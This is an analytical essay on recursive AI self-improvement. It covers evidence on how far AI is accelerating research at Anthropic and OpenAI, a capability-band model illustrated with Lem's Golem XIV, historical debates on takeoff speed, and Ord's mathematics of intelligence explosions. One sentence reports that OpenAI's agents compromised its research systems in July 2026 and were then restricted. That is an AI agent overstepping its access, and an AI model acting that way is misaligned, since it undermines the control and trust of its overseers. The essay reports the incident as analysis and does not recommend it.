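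These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a fifth of a researcher's decisions were bad choices, the best model would improve on about 29% of them overall. It could be a useful adviser, especially if the researcher can recognize its good suggestions, but it would be a poor replacement.

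In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions from unpublished work, which had no ready-made score. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, though they show that agents can do all the practical work of a study without producing research that experts accept.

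There is also some doubt about whether agents are getting better at real research. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. But OpenAI reports that agents' success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, including on longer tasks. Both may be right, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents and may have learned to choose more suitable ones. OpenAI's analysis also includes only tasks with a clear outcome, so it probably excludes much of the most open-ended work.

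### The limit set by the remaining steps

Even if AI does most of the work, research may not go much faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 80 of them instantly. The other 20 hours remain, so the project goes five times as fast at most. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of

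1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The table shows the result for a few values.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

Automating the last few steps of research speeds it up the most. If AI does its share of the work instantly, raising that share from 50% to 80% increases the maximum overall speedup from 2 times to 5 times, while raising it from 80% to 95% increases the maximum from 5 times to 20 times. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its work and gain fairly little speed, then speed up sharply as it automated the rest.

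Waiting for experiments lowers the limit further. Suppose the 100 hours of work also involve 60 hours of waiting for experiments. If AI does 80 hours of the work instantly, the total falls from 160 hours to 80, so the project goes only twice as fast. Researchers can work on something else while they wait, as long as there are enough computers for the extra experiments. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but it also had much more computing power by then.

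Anthropic has already run into a bottleneck of this kind. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and people could not review it all quickly enough. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Even so, some people think the figure implies a large gain in research output. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and uses standard economic models of how coding combines with other work.

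In a simple model, coding and all other work count equally, and research output is the square root of their product. Eight times as much code then yields about 2.8 times as much research. If coding counts for only a quarter of the total, the same increase yields about 1.7 times as much. The gain is also smaller if much of the extra code is for projects that researchers would previously have considered too unimportant to pursue.

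### How much faster research has become

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

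This conclusion rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the change. But this ratio compares index points gained per year, and a different scale could give a different result.

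Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analyzed. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories, possibly because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. METR lists that slow progress as one way it might have overestimated the acceleration. It also warns that the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

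A faster pace is not necessarily due to AI. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's findings are closer to this than they first appear. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, that share alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is a large effect but short of a doubling. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated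 research.

The employees' estimates are much higher. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. They may be overestimating, as people often do. In May, METR had found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. But a twelvefold gain in people's work could also be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. By Amdahl's law, overall progress would double if that work had taken about 55% of the time and the rest had not sped up.

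Employees told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people rather than working autonomously. The 26% figure supports this. If it is a share of working time, and AI made all of that work instantaneous, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would also require AI to speed up much of the work that people still lead.

A faster pace does not by itself mean that the feedback ratio is above 1. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current view.

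Other researchers cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. This may well be true, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had already reported that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

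### What people still supply

People still choose most of the problems. Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at judging which goals to pursue. High-level planning makes up a very small share of what agents at OpenAI write, but this is weak evidence because choosing an experiment takes far fewer words than programming it.

Anthropic argues that this gap may matter less than it seems, because important new ideas are rare and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If choosing a direction took only 5% of the effort and AI did the rest instantly, research could run up to 20 times as fast. But a bad choice of direction can waste the other 95%, so the time a decision takes is a poor measure of its importance.

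People also judge the results. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes to its code, which relieves some of the pressure on human reviewers. Anthropic's test on past changes showed that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. That is impressive because its engineers had missed those bugs. But reviewing code is easier than judging whether a surprising experimental result is real.

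The third contribution is computing power, which people buy, house and allocate. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The computing power used for one important kind of training dropped sharply. In August, when OpenAI imposed further restrictions on its Astra model, researchers moved much of the computing power to other models.

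If the system is the whole laboratory, including its researchers, then choosing problems and judging results happen inside it, and it needs outside companies only for computing power, through the chips and electricity they supply. If the system is only the AI models, their scaffolds and the computers they already have, the researchers are also outside it.

Even then, human involvement counts as outside help only if the improvement depends on it. A manager who approves every experiment may only delay the research, and a decision to pause training or release a model controls what the AI may do without making it better at research. But the improvement does depend on a person who chooses a promising problem that the AI would have overlooked, or catches a false result that it would have built on.

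The laboratories' figures mostly show who did the work, so they do not distinguish between these cases. A better test would give agents a fixed amount of computing power, let them choose their own research, and compare the resulting model with one that people and agents built together with the same amount. The agents would still have outside help from the human-written text they were trained on and from whoever built the computers, but not from anyone's day-to-day judgment.

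## Capability bands: more than one threshold

Even AI agents that could choose and carry out their own research might improve for a while and then stop. Passing the starting threshold only means that a system can begin to improve, and there may be further thresholds above it. These would divide capability into bands. A capability band is a range of capability that a system can climb through unaided but needs help to rise above. Other writers call these bands zones, layers, plateaus or rungs.

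### A worked example

Suppose a single number measures capability and workable designs exist only at levels 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. Suppose also that a system can build a successor up to 50% more capable than itself.

| Level of system | Highest level it could build | Next workable design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Stuck |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Improves |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5 | Stuck |
| 5 | 7.5 | 6 | Improves |
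| 6 | 9 | 9 | Improves |
| 9 | 13.5 | None | Stops |

The bands are {1}, {2, 3} and {5, 6, 9}. A system at level 1 never improves, one at level 2 improves once and stops, and one at level 5 reaches 9. A system's improvement from 2 to 3 does not indicate that its next attempt will fail.

If systems could build successors up to 70% more capable, a system at level 3 could build one as high as level 5.1, and the upper two bands would merge. A system at level 1 would still be stuck, because reaching level 2 requires a 100% improvement.

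The widest gap, from 6 to 9, is not a barrier in either case, because a more capable system can build further above its own level. If every system could build at most two levels above itself, a system could climb from 1 to 6 but not reach 9. The bands therefore depend on both which designs work and how design ability grows with capability.

A system can get past a gap with outside help. If an engineer gives a system at level 3 the design for level 5, it can then climb to level 9 without further help.

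A wider search may also be enough. Suppose it takes a day to find a design that is 50% better, and ten times as long for each further ten percentage points. A system at level 3 would need up to 100 days to find a design at level 5. A system at level 1 would need 100,000 days, or about 270 years, to find a design at level 2.

A system can cross some gaps only by getting worse for a while. Suppose a system at level 3 could reach level 5 by replacing its memory and then its planner, but would perform at level 2 with only the new memory. It would never start if it accepted only improvements. If it accepted the temporary loss, it could go on to replace the planner, provided that it was still capable enough at level 2 or that an unaltered copy did the work. The obstacle is the number of parts that have to change together, which a limit of 50% or 70% does not measure.

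### Lem's zones of silence

The fullest account of capability bands is in a work of fiction, Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, part of his book *Imaginary Magnitude*. Golem, a supercomputer built to plan wars, refuses to do so and lectures to scientists instead. In Lecture XLIII, it describes how its mind grew and what kinds of mind may lie above it.

Golem asks its audience to imagine enlarging a human brain like a balloon. Its IQ rises to 200, 300 and 400, and then it enters a "zone of silence", where it has grown too much to work as it did before but not enough to work in a new way. If it gets through, it comes out far more capable, and its intelligence keeps rising until it meets another zone. A mind between two zones can go on learning forever, but only in its own way.

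Without the story, the argument is roughly this:

1. As a mind grows, its old functions eventually fail before new ones can replace them.
2. These failures cluster at certain levels, which divides capability into layers.
3. A mind can describe itself only as well as its own level allows, and it needs richer means than that to build a mind at the next level.
4. It therefore cannot know in advance whether a particular way across will work.
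5. The same is true at every level, so crossing one zone is no guarantee of crossing the next.
6. A self-improving mind must therefore either stop at each zone or take a gamble.

Evolution cannot cross a zone of silence because an animal whose brain has stopped working does not survive. Golem crossed by splitting itself into two parts, one of which rebuilt the other. It also prepared a routine to revive itself if the attempt failed, but later realized that the routine would have been useless and that it had been lucky. An earlier machine, Golem XIII, took a different route, rose higher and broke down.

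Some minds may cross one zone in a form that prevents them from ever crossing another. Golem compares them with insects, which have more species than all other animals together but cannot escape the consequences of their external skeletons.

Lem did not necessarily believe all this. On his official website, Lem.pl, he says he shares many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of man, but not its view that human emotions are redundant. These comments don't show what he thought about the zones of silence.

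The claim that a mind lacks the means to build the next one is too strong if taken literally, since Golem itself crossed a threshold. Golem supports the claim by comparing a mind with a formal system that, as Gödel showed, cannot prove every truth. But we can easily write down a stronger system by adding a new axiom stating that the old system is consistent, which the old system cannot prove. A simple program could repeat this step indefinitely. The old system still cannot prove that the new one is free of contradictions, so the comparison supports only the weaker claim that a mind has no guarantee of success.

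*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes the introspection threshold, a similar idea about self-description. It is a single threshold, whereas Lem imagined that each new level needs a richer description than the last. A program can have its complete code at any level, so any barrier of this kind must come from failing to understand the code.

Ruin is also less of a danger for software than for Golem. A system that keeps an archive of earlier versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, can try again after a change fails, though the archive doesn't help it find a better design.

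### Kelly's ladder and landscape

Kevin Kelly makes a simpler case for several thresholds in *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, on his blog The Technium. Some minds can only imagine a greater mind, and Kelly thinks people may be among them. Others can design one, but the mind they create may be unable to design one greater than itself.

He compares levels of intelligence to a ladder with unevenly spaced rungs, on which a mind and its successors might manage four jumps and fail at the fifth. But he doubts that intelligence has only one dimension, and prefers to picture a landscape with many hills. Each hill is a type of mind, and a mind climbs by becoming better adapted to its type. It can get stuck at the top of a low hill even though there are higher hills elsewhere.

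In this picture, a worse mind can have better prospects than a better one. A program whose every routine depends on the quirks of one computer chip may be very fast, but a slower and more general program is easier to move to a new chip. Kelly offers the landscape only as a possibility, and says we are totally ignorant of its shape, which may be smooth or very rough.

### Plateaus and a stall at the human level

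In November 1996, several people argued about such barriers in *Re: Zones of Thought*, a mailing-list discussion among enthusiasts of future technology. Yudkowsky (1996) thought it absurd that superhuman minds would stop at an intermediate level, since a smarter being is better at inventing even smarter ones. Hanson (1996) replied that the task might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to improve.

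Hal Finney (1996) agreed with Hanson but also proposed that minds might reach plateaus they could leave only through a fundamental breakthrough. He compared these plateaus to the different sizes of infinity. Adding one item to an infinite set, or doubling the set, makes it no larger, but the set of all its *subsets* is larger, just as a set of three things has eight subsets. Anders Sandberg (1996) noted that this resembles *Golem XIV*, in which each step up also involves choosing between incompatible forms of superintelligence.

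Finney's comparison shows that repeating one kind of step may never reach the next level. But it does not show that every level needs a new breakthrough, because one operation, forming the set of all subsets of an infinite set, always produces a larger infinity. A mind that found an equally general method could use it at every level.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that speed alone would be enough. Computing power was doubling about every two years. If the researchers were programs, each doubling would make them think twice as fast. The next doubling would take two years, the one after that a year, then six months and so on, and the total time would never exceed four years.

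This calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, which Hanson doubted. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the last, the researchers' extra speed would cancel the extra difficulty, and every doubling would still take two years. The calculation also doesn't address Finney's view that being smart is more than being fast.

Two years later, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) took barriers more seriously. He described an AI's intelligence as the result of its computing power and the efficiency of its code. A more intelligent AI can make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent still. The AI reaches a bottleneck if further gains in intelligence hardly improve the code.

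He thought an AI might get past a bottleneck by searching longer and more widely, but not if the cause lay deep in its architecture, the overall plan of the program. An AI that did not understand its architecture could tune its existing parts but could not design new abilities. He saw a precedent in EURISKO, which could not program itself to work in new subjects. He expected an AI to get stuck at this stage, below the human level, and then to quickly surpass people once it understood its own design.

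Yudkowsky took seriously an objection from the philosopher Max More, who doubted that a human-level AI would quickly become vastly superhuman. People all have roughly the same level of intelligence, and Yudkowsky admitted that there might be a universal bottleneck at that level. He thought "the same place as all the other sentients" was not a bad guess for where AIs would stop improving.

His best reply was that people do not wire their own brains. Genes control a much simpler process that does the wiring, and the human level may be where that process stalled. We can infer little from this about where a programmer with human abilities would stall. He still thought an AI with too little computing power might remain at the human level for years, but no more than ten, because faster computers would eventually let it advance. If other people built those computers, the AI would have passed the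 human level with outside help.

A single barrier at the human level seems less likely now that AI has passed people in some parts of research but not in others. Anthropic's models sped up a training program far more than a skilled person could in a working day, but the company still considered Claude much worse than people at choosing goals. A system like this could stop improving itself because of its weakest ability rather than its overall level.

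### Whether workable designs are rare

Capability bands depend on gaps between workable designs, so they are less plausible if such designs are common. Chalmers thought minds could vary in so many ways that a search was unlikely to get stuck. Suppose each possible change to a design has an independent 1% chance of improving it. The chance that no change helps is about 37% if there are 100 possible changes, but only about one in 23,000 if there are 1,000.

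In real designs, however, changes depend on each other. A program with half its parts converted to a new format usually doesn't run, much as a brain in a zone of silence doesn't work. A better design may exist but require dozens of changes at once.

The size of a gap also depends on how a system represents itself. For example, Lenat brought good designs closer together by dividing EURISKO's heuristics into small labeled parts.

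*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents with a fixed model and a changeable scaffold. It assumes that there is a best scaffold each model can construct. If the agent can reach only a fixed set of programs, its improvement eventually levels off. But an agent might write a new debugging tool partway through a task and then use it to build programs it couldn't build before. Its progress could then come in jumps, and might even become runaway improvement. The upper edge of a band can therefore move as a system improves its tools, although a fixed model may still limit how far.

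None of this supports the claim that barriers cluster into layers, and Golem says it doesn't know why they do. The insects' skeletons and the limits of protein, which Golem blames for halting the growth of the human brain, are obstacles with different causes, and there is no obvious reason why they should appear at the same level of capability.

### Copies, speed and other directions

A system that cannot build a better design might make many copies of itself or run faster. Suppose it has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the next design on each try and makes 1,000 tries a day. It will need about 2,700 years on average. A million copies that try different things will need about a day. But if the system cannot express the idea behind the next design, its chance is zero and no number of copies will help.

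Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Deeper search makes the same chess program much stronger and may let it find plans that nobody programmed into it. But in research, copies may share the same blind spots, and each idea may take weeks to test. Golem also expects higher minds to need more and more energy, until one in the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it. A system that had to build a power station before it could search widely enough would rely on much more than its own intelligence.

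If capability has many dimensions, a system may be able to go around a barrier, so the barrier holds only if it blocks every route. Suppose a system at level 3 is good at writing programs but poor at judging experiments, and cannot build anything at level 5. It might first build another level 3 system that is worse at programming but better at judging experiments, and that system might be able to build one at level 5.

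More dimensions do not remove the problem altogether, since the system still has to find the route. But with more dimensions, a single score cannot show where the bands are, because two systems with the same score may differ in whether they can improve.

### Finding what one cannot design

Kelly added another type of mind after conversations with the historian George Dyson. This type cannot design a greater mind, but can create a platform on which one emerges. Kelly and Dyson thought people might be doing this with the web and Google, although the emerging intelligence was still "rather dimwitted".

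Language models are a better example. People write the training program and choose the text, but nobody designs the billions of weights that result. The models can do things that the people who trained them cannot do or fully explain. This is strong evidence against Lem's claim that a mind must already have richer means to produce the next one. Training is also a general method that people have used for one model after another.

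A process like this still needs a way to tell which results are better. People can often recognize a better chess move or proof that they could not have found, but it is much harder to recognize better judgment about which research will matter in twenty years.

Lem's claim that tasks can be solved only from a higher level of intelligence is most plausible when a system can neither produce a better answer nor recognize one. A band's upper edge may be where the system's tests stop working, even if its search could go further.

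### Sudden and smooth gains with scale

Researchers have a lot of evidence about what happens as language models get larger. If new abilities appeared suddenly at certain sizes, that might suggest distinct levels of capability.

A well-known 2022 paper by Jason Wei and others described abilities of this kind. Smaller models did no better than chance on certain tasks, while larger ones did much better. But *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Wei and his coauthors also found that many abilities improve smoothly with size, that some get worse, and that on some tasks no model does better than chance.

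Rylan Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that the choice of measure can create the apparent jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes the dispute. Suppose an answer has ten words and counts as correct only if every word is right. A model that gets each word right 50% of the time, independently, gets 0.1% of its answers right. At 70% per word it gets about 3% right, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. The model improves steadily at choosing words, but its score on whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

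This cannot explain every jump. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, measured the probability that small models gave the correct next word, which can rise gradually. They studied five sizes of model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten versions of each with different random starting weights. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next.

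The jump came at a different time in each version, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten versions of the two largest models learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The cause was a change in the models' attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model uses to predict the next word. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns for 16 small parts of the model into a checkpoint saved just before the jump, the checkpoint recovered most of the gain.

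This resembles crossing a gap with a little outside help, since the earlier version lacked only a few patterns. But most of the models learned those patterns without help when trained for longer, so the gap was not permanent. The models were tiny by present standards, and the tasks were much simpler than designing a better model.

Overall progress can be smooth even when individual skills improve suddenly. If a model learns 1,000 skills, each in one jump but at different times, a single jump adds only 0.1% of the total gain in its average score.

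In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for jumps in AI capability by testing 41 models on about 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from U.S. occupations. People with experience in the work judged whether each result was good enough to use without editing. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models rose from roughly 60% to 70% on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

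Success rates also fell only slowly as tasks got longer, by about 7 percentage points on average when a task took ten times as long. The decline was steeper in some kinds of job than in others, and in about half of them it was too small to distinguish from zero. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI ability rises across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps.

METR found that success rates fall much more steeply with task length on research and software tasks, so a modest improvement can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success within a narrow range of lengths. The decline is likely steeper because an early mistake in a long program can ruin everything that follows, whereas a report with one weak paragraph may still be usable. Self-improvement is probably closer to METR's tasks than to ordinary jobs, so the smooth results from ordinary jobs are only weak evidence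 that it would also be gradual.

Mertens and colleagues found that larger models had their biggest advantage on short tasks, while newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. This suggests that making a model larger does not fully substitute for improving it in other ways, although newer models differ from older ones in too many respects to isolate the cause.

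All this evidence concerns models that people enlarged or retrained. It shows that workable designs are fairly closely spaced when people supply more computing power and data, but not that a model could get from one to the next by itself. A gap exists when no better design is within the system's reach. A large jump in ability doesn't imply a gap, because the jump may be easy to make if it takes only a small change in design.

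### Gaps and slow spells

A long period without improvement is also poor evidence of a gap. When the feedback ratio is below 1, efficiency keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

With a ratio of one third, for example, each doubling might take twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the fifth ends after 31 months and the sixth after 63. After five years, an observer would have seen no doubling for 29 months and might think the system was stuck, even though the next one was three months away.

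Adding computing power can help distinguish a slow spell from a gap. In a slow spell, more computing power usually brings some improvement sooner. At a gap, doubling it may change nothing, while a hundredfold increase might let the system find the missing design and improve greatly at once. The system may also improve easily for a while after crossing a gap, whereas in a slow spell each improvement is harder than the last.

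The two can occur together. In Burtsev's model, progress within one approach to AI slows as it nears that approach's limit. The slowdown is temporary if the system can find a better approach by itself; otherwise, the system has reached the edge of its band.

A feedback ratio above 1 does not rule out a gap ahead. In the worked example, a system at level 5 improves by 20%, its successor improves by 50%, and then progress stops.

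## What thresholds imply for takeoff speed

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human capability to far beyond it. If self-improvement has a threshold, it is tempting to conclude that the takeoff must be sudden:

1. Below the threshold, people do the improving.
2. Above it, the system improves itself.
3. Therefore progress jumps when a system crosses the threshold.

A starting threshold for self-improvement doesn't imply a sudden takeoff, because a system that has only just become able to improve itself is probably bad at it. Suppose a laboratory's researchers make 100 units of progress a month. Their AI crosses the starting threshold, adds 1 unit in its first month, and doubles its contribution every month after that. Total monthly progress is then 101, 102, 104, 108, 116, 132, 164 and 228 units. The AI first contributes more than the researchers in the eighth month, but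 total progress doesn't jump then either. It rises by 39% that month, compared with 24% the month before and 56% the month after.

This takeoff is fast because the AI's contribution doubles every month, and it would be slow if each doubling took ten years. The threshold is easy to notice only if the system works alone, because in that case progress starts from nothing.

Human help therefore makes the start of takeoff more gradual. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a gradual takeoff in which early coding models speed up AI research a little, later models speed it up more, and nearly human-level models do most of the research.

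Amdahl's law implies that removing the last human bottleneck at the end of automation could cause a sharper change. This might happen long after the AI first became able to improve itself.

### Bostrom's crossover point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for a fast takeoff in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his formula as

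rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort triples while improvement becomes twice as hard, progress is 1.5 times as fast. The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on how the two quantities change.

Bostrom expected optimization power to rise twice, first when human-level AI attracted more money and researchers, and again after the system reached the "crossover", beyond which it does most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance might fall if researchers found one last missing insight, bought much more hardware, or let the AI read the whole internet. He concluded that a takeoff was more likely to last minutes to days, or months to years, than decades or centuries.

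The crossover is different from the starting threshold. An AI might do 90% of the work on its successor and still be unable to make progress without the people who do the other 10%. It would be past the crossover but below the starting threshold.

The guide breaks Bostrom's argument into ten steps. The step it identifies as most controversial assumes that if optimization power is high relative to recalcitrance before the crossover, then either progress is already explosive or the crossover is near. In the guide's hypothetical example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, which hardly helps them make the next improvement. To reach the crossover, Google would need products that helped with nearly everything its employees do.

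More effort does not always bring faster progress either. The guide compares government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of progress and finds surprisingly little connection. This is a quick comparison in a single field, but it is a reason not to assume that more money produces more optimization power.

Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to fall also look weaker now. In the discussion below the guide, one participant asks why a human-level AI that could read the internet very fast would not have done so before reaching human level. Language models do learn from an enormous amount of online text before they can do much research. A laboratory that already trains on most of the available text and buys all the chips it can afford has less to gain suddenly from more text or more chips.

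In the guide's own model, outside help again makes the start less abrupt. Two projects begin at a tenth of the size of the world and grow at the same rate. The first supplies all its own inputs, while the second also gets inputs from the world. When each project doubles in size from 0.1 to 0.2, the first project's inputs also double, but the second's rise only from 1.1 to 1.2, or about 9%. The first project therefore speeds up much sooner, and the second reaches its crossover only when it is as large as the world.

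### Whether a slightly worse self-improver comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a more gradual takeoff, mainly because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. People will therefore probably build an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before one that is good at it, and a good one before an excellent one. The earlier versions would be valuable enough for people to use, so their effects would be visible.

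Christiano also proposed a test of takeoff speed. He expected world output to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so annual growth would rise from about 3% to 19% before reaching 100%. Even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a mediocre self-improver might come only days before an excellent one. He returned to the nuclear pile, in which multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 have very different results. They do, but only after many generations. After 1,000 generations, the first pile has about 37% of its original neutrons and the second has about 2.7 times its original number. This takes one second if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, but 250 years if a generation is a new AI model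 every three months. A tiny difference in a feedback loop can therefore matter enormously, but how soon it matters depends on the generation time.

Another example is chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours but who have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano explains this by saying that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, whereas developers try to make each AI system as useful as they can. If general intelligence is useful, developers should therefore find weak forms of it early. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because human evolution shows that some small changes in design produce very large gains.

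Christiano gives a good reason to expect a smoother path than evolution's, but his argument assumes that intermediate designs exist, and they may not if capability comes in bands. In the worked example, there are workable designs at levels 6 and 9 but none in between, so nobody can build a slightly worse version of the level 9 design. Evidence from increasingly large language models supports Christiano so far, though people supplied the extra data and computing power.

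### One system or many

A takeoff could also seem sudden to everyone outside the project that achieves it. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether one small project could improve itself in private and suddenly emerge far ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson's main test case was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse seen in public. He was right about where the technology was going, but his tools did not seem to make his team radically productive, even at improving those tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

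Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen modern software. In his view, most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A project that works alone has to find all these insights itself, while its rivals copy and trade them. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread this way, with information leaking so easily that no single group of farmers or manufacturers displaced all the others.

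Yudkowsky thought two other factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. One was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. The other was the advantage that each success gives in winning the next. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

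Engelbart's case is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. A mouse speeds up only a small part of the work of inventing a better mouse, just as a faster search engine speeds up only a small part of Google's work on a better one. An AI that can do research might speed up nearly all the work of building its successor, which no earlier tool has done.

Hanson's point about leaks applies even when feedback is strong. A laboratory whose feedback ratio is well above 1 from its own work alone can pull away from the others, at least until they copy its discoveries. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both automating their research, which looks more like Hanson's picture of competing projects. But each relied on a few very general models rather than many small tools bought from other firms, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

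### Why the length of each turn matters

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a takeoff that would be over in four years. He used the sum that Yudkowsky later put to Hanson, in which each doubling of computing speed halves the time, in years, that the next one takes:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In this model, speed becomes infinite after four years. The model ignores the time it takes to build a chip factory.

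Ord uses the example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* to show that the infinity comes from the shrinking generation time, which is the length of each turn of the feedback loop. Most people would probably attribute it to the growth in speed.

Suppose a system's capability is A, and each generation adds A². If capability starts at 2 and each generation takes a year, it reaches 6 after one year, 42 after two, 1,806 after three, more than 3 million after four and more than 10 trillion after five. This is faster than any exponential, but capability is still finite on every date, because only a finite number of generations can happen before then and each adds a finite amount. So capability can't have a vertical asymptote if the generation time is fixed, however large the gains.

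The usual continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with time in years, obscures this. Its gains also start small and grow rapidly, but every tiny gain contributes to the next one immediately, and A goes from the same starting point of 2 to infinity in six months.

Ord calls growth that reaches infinity in a finite time "singular". Let Tₙ be the time that the nth turn takes, and ΔAₙ the capability that it adds. Growth is singular only if it meets two conditions:

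- **The Zeno condition:** the turns get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, or ∑Tₙ < ∞.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the gains add up to more than any limit, or ∑ΔAₙ = ∞.

Solomonoff's example meets both. If the nth turn takes 1/n years instead, the first ten turns take about 2.9 years and the first hundred about 5.2. The total grows without limit, so this case fails the Zeno condition even though the turns become as short as you like. If the nth turn takes 1/n² years, infinitely many turns take about 1.64 years in total.

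A system cannot make up for failing one condition by doing extremely well on the other. Ord illustrates this with two imaginary systems. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, yet the system is not singular. The second is singular, even though its nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A.

But the distinction looks less important in practice once we work out how long each example takes. Starting from A = 1, the first system reaches a 620-digit number in 25 months. The second takes more than nine years to gain ten units and about a century to reach infinity. The first would be much more worrying to live through.

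Ord also finds that growth in continuous models can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, as in dA/dt = A log A, but only in a narrow range of cases. Once the model includes generation time, this kind of growth becomes the normal result whenever gains grow faster than capability itself.

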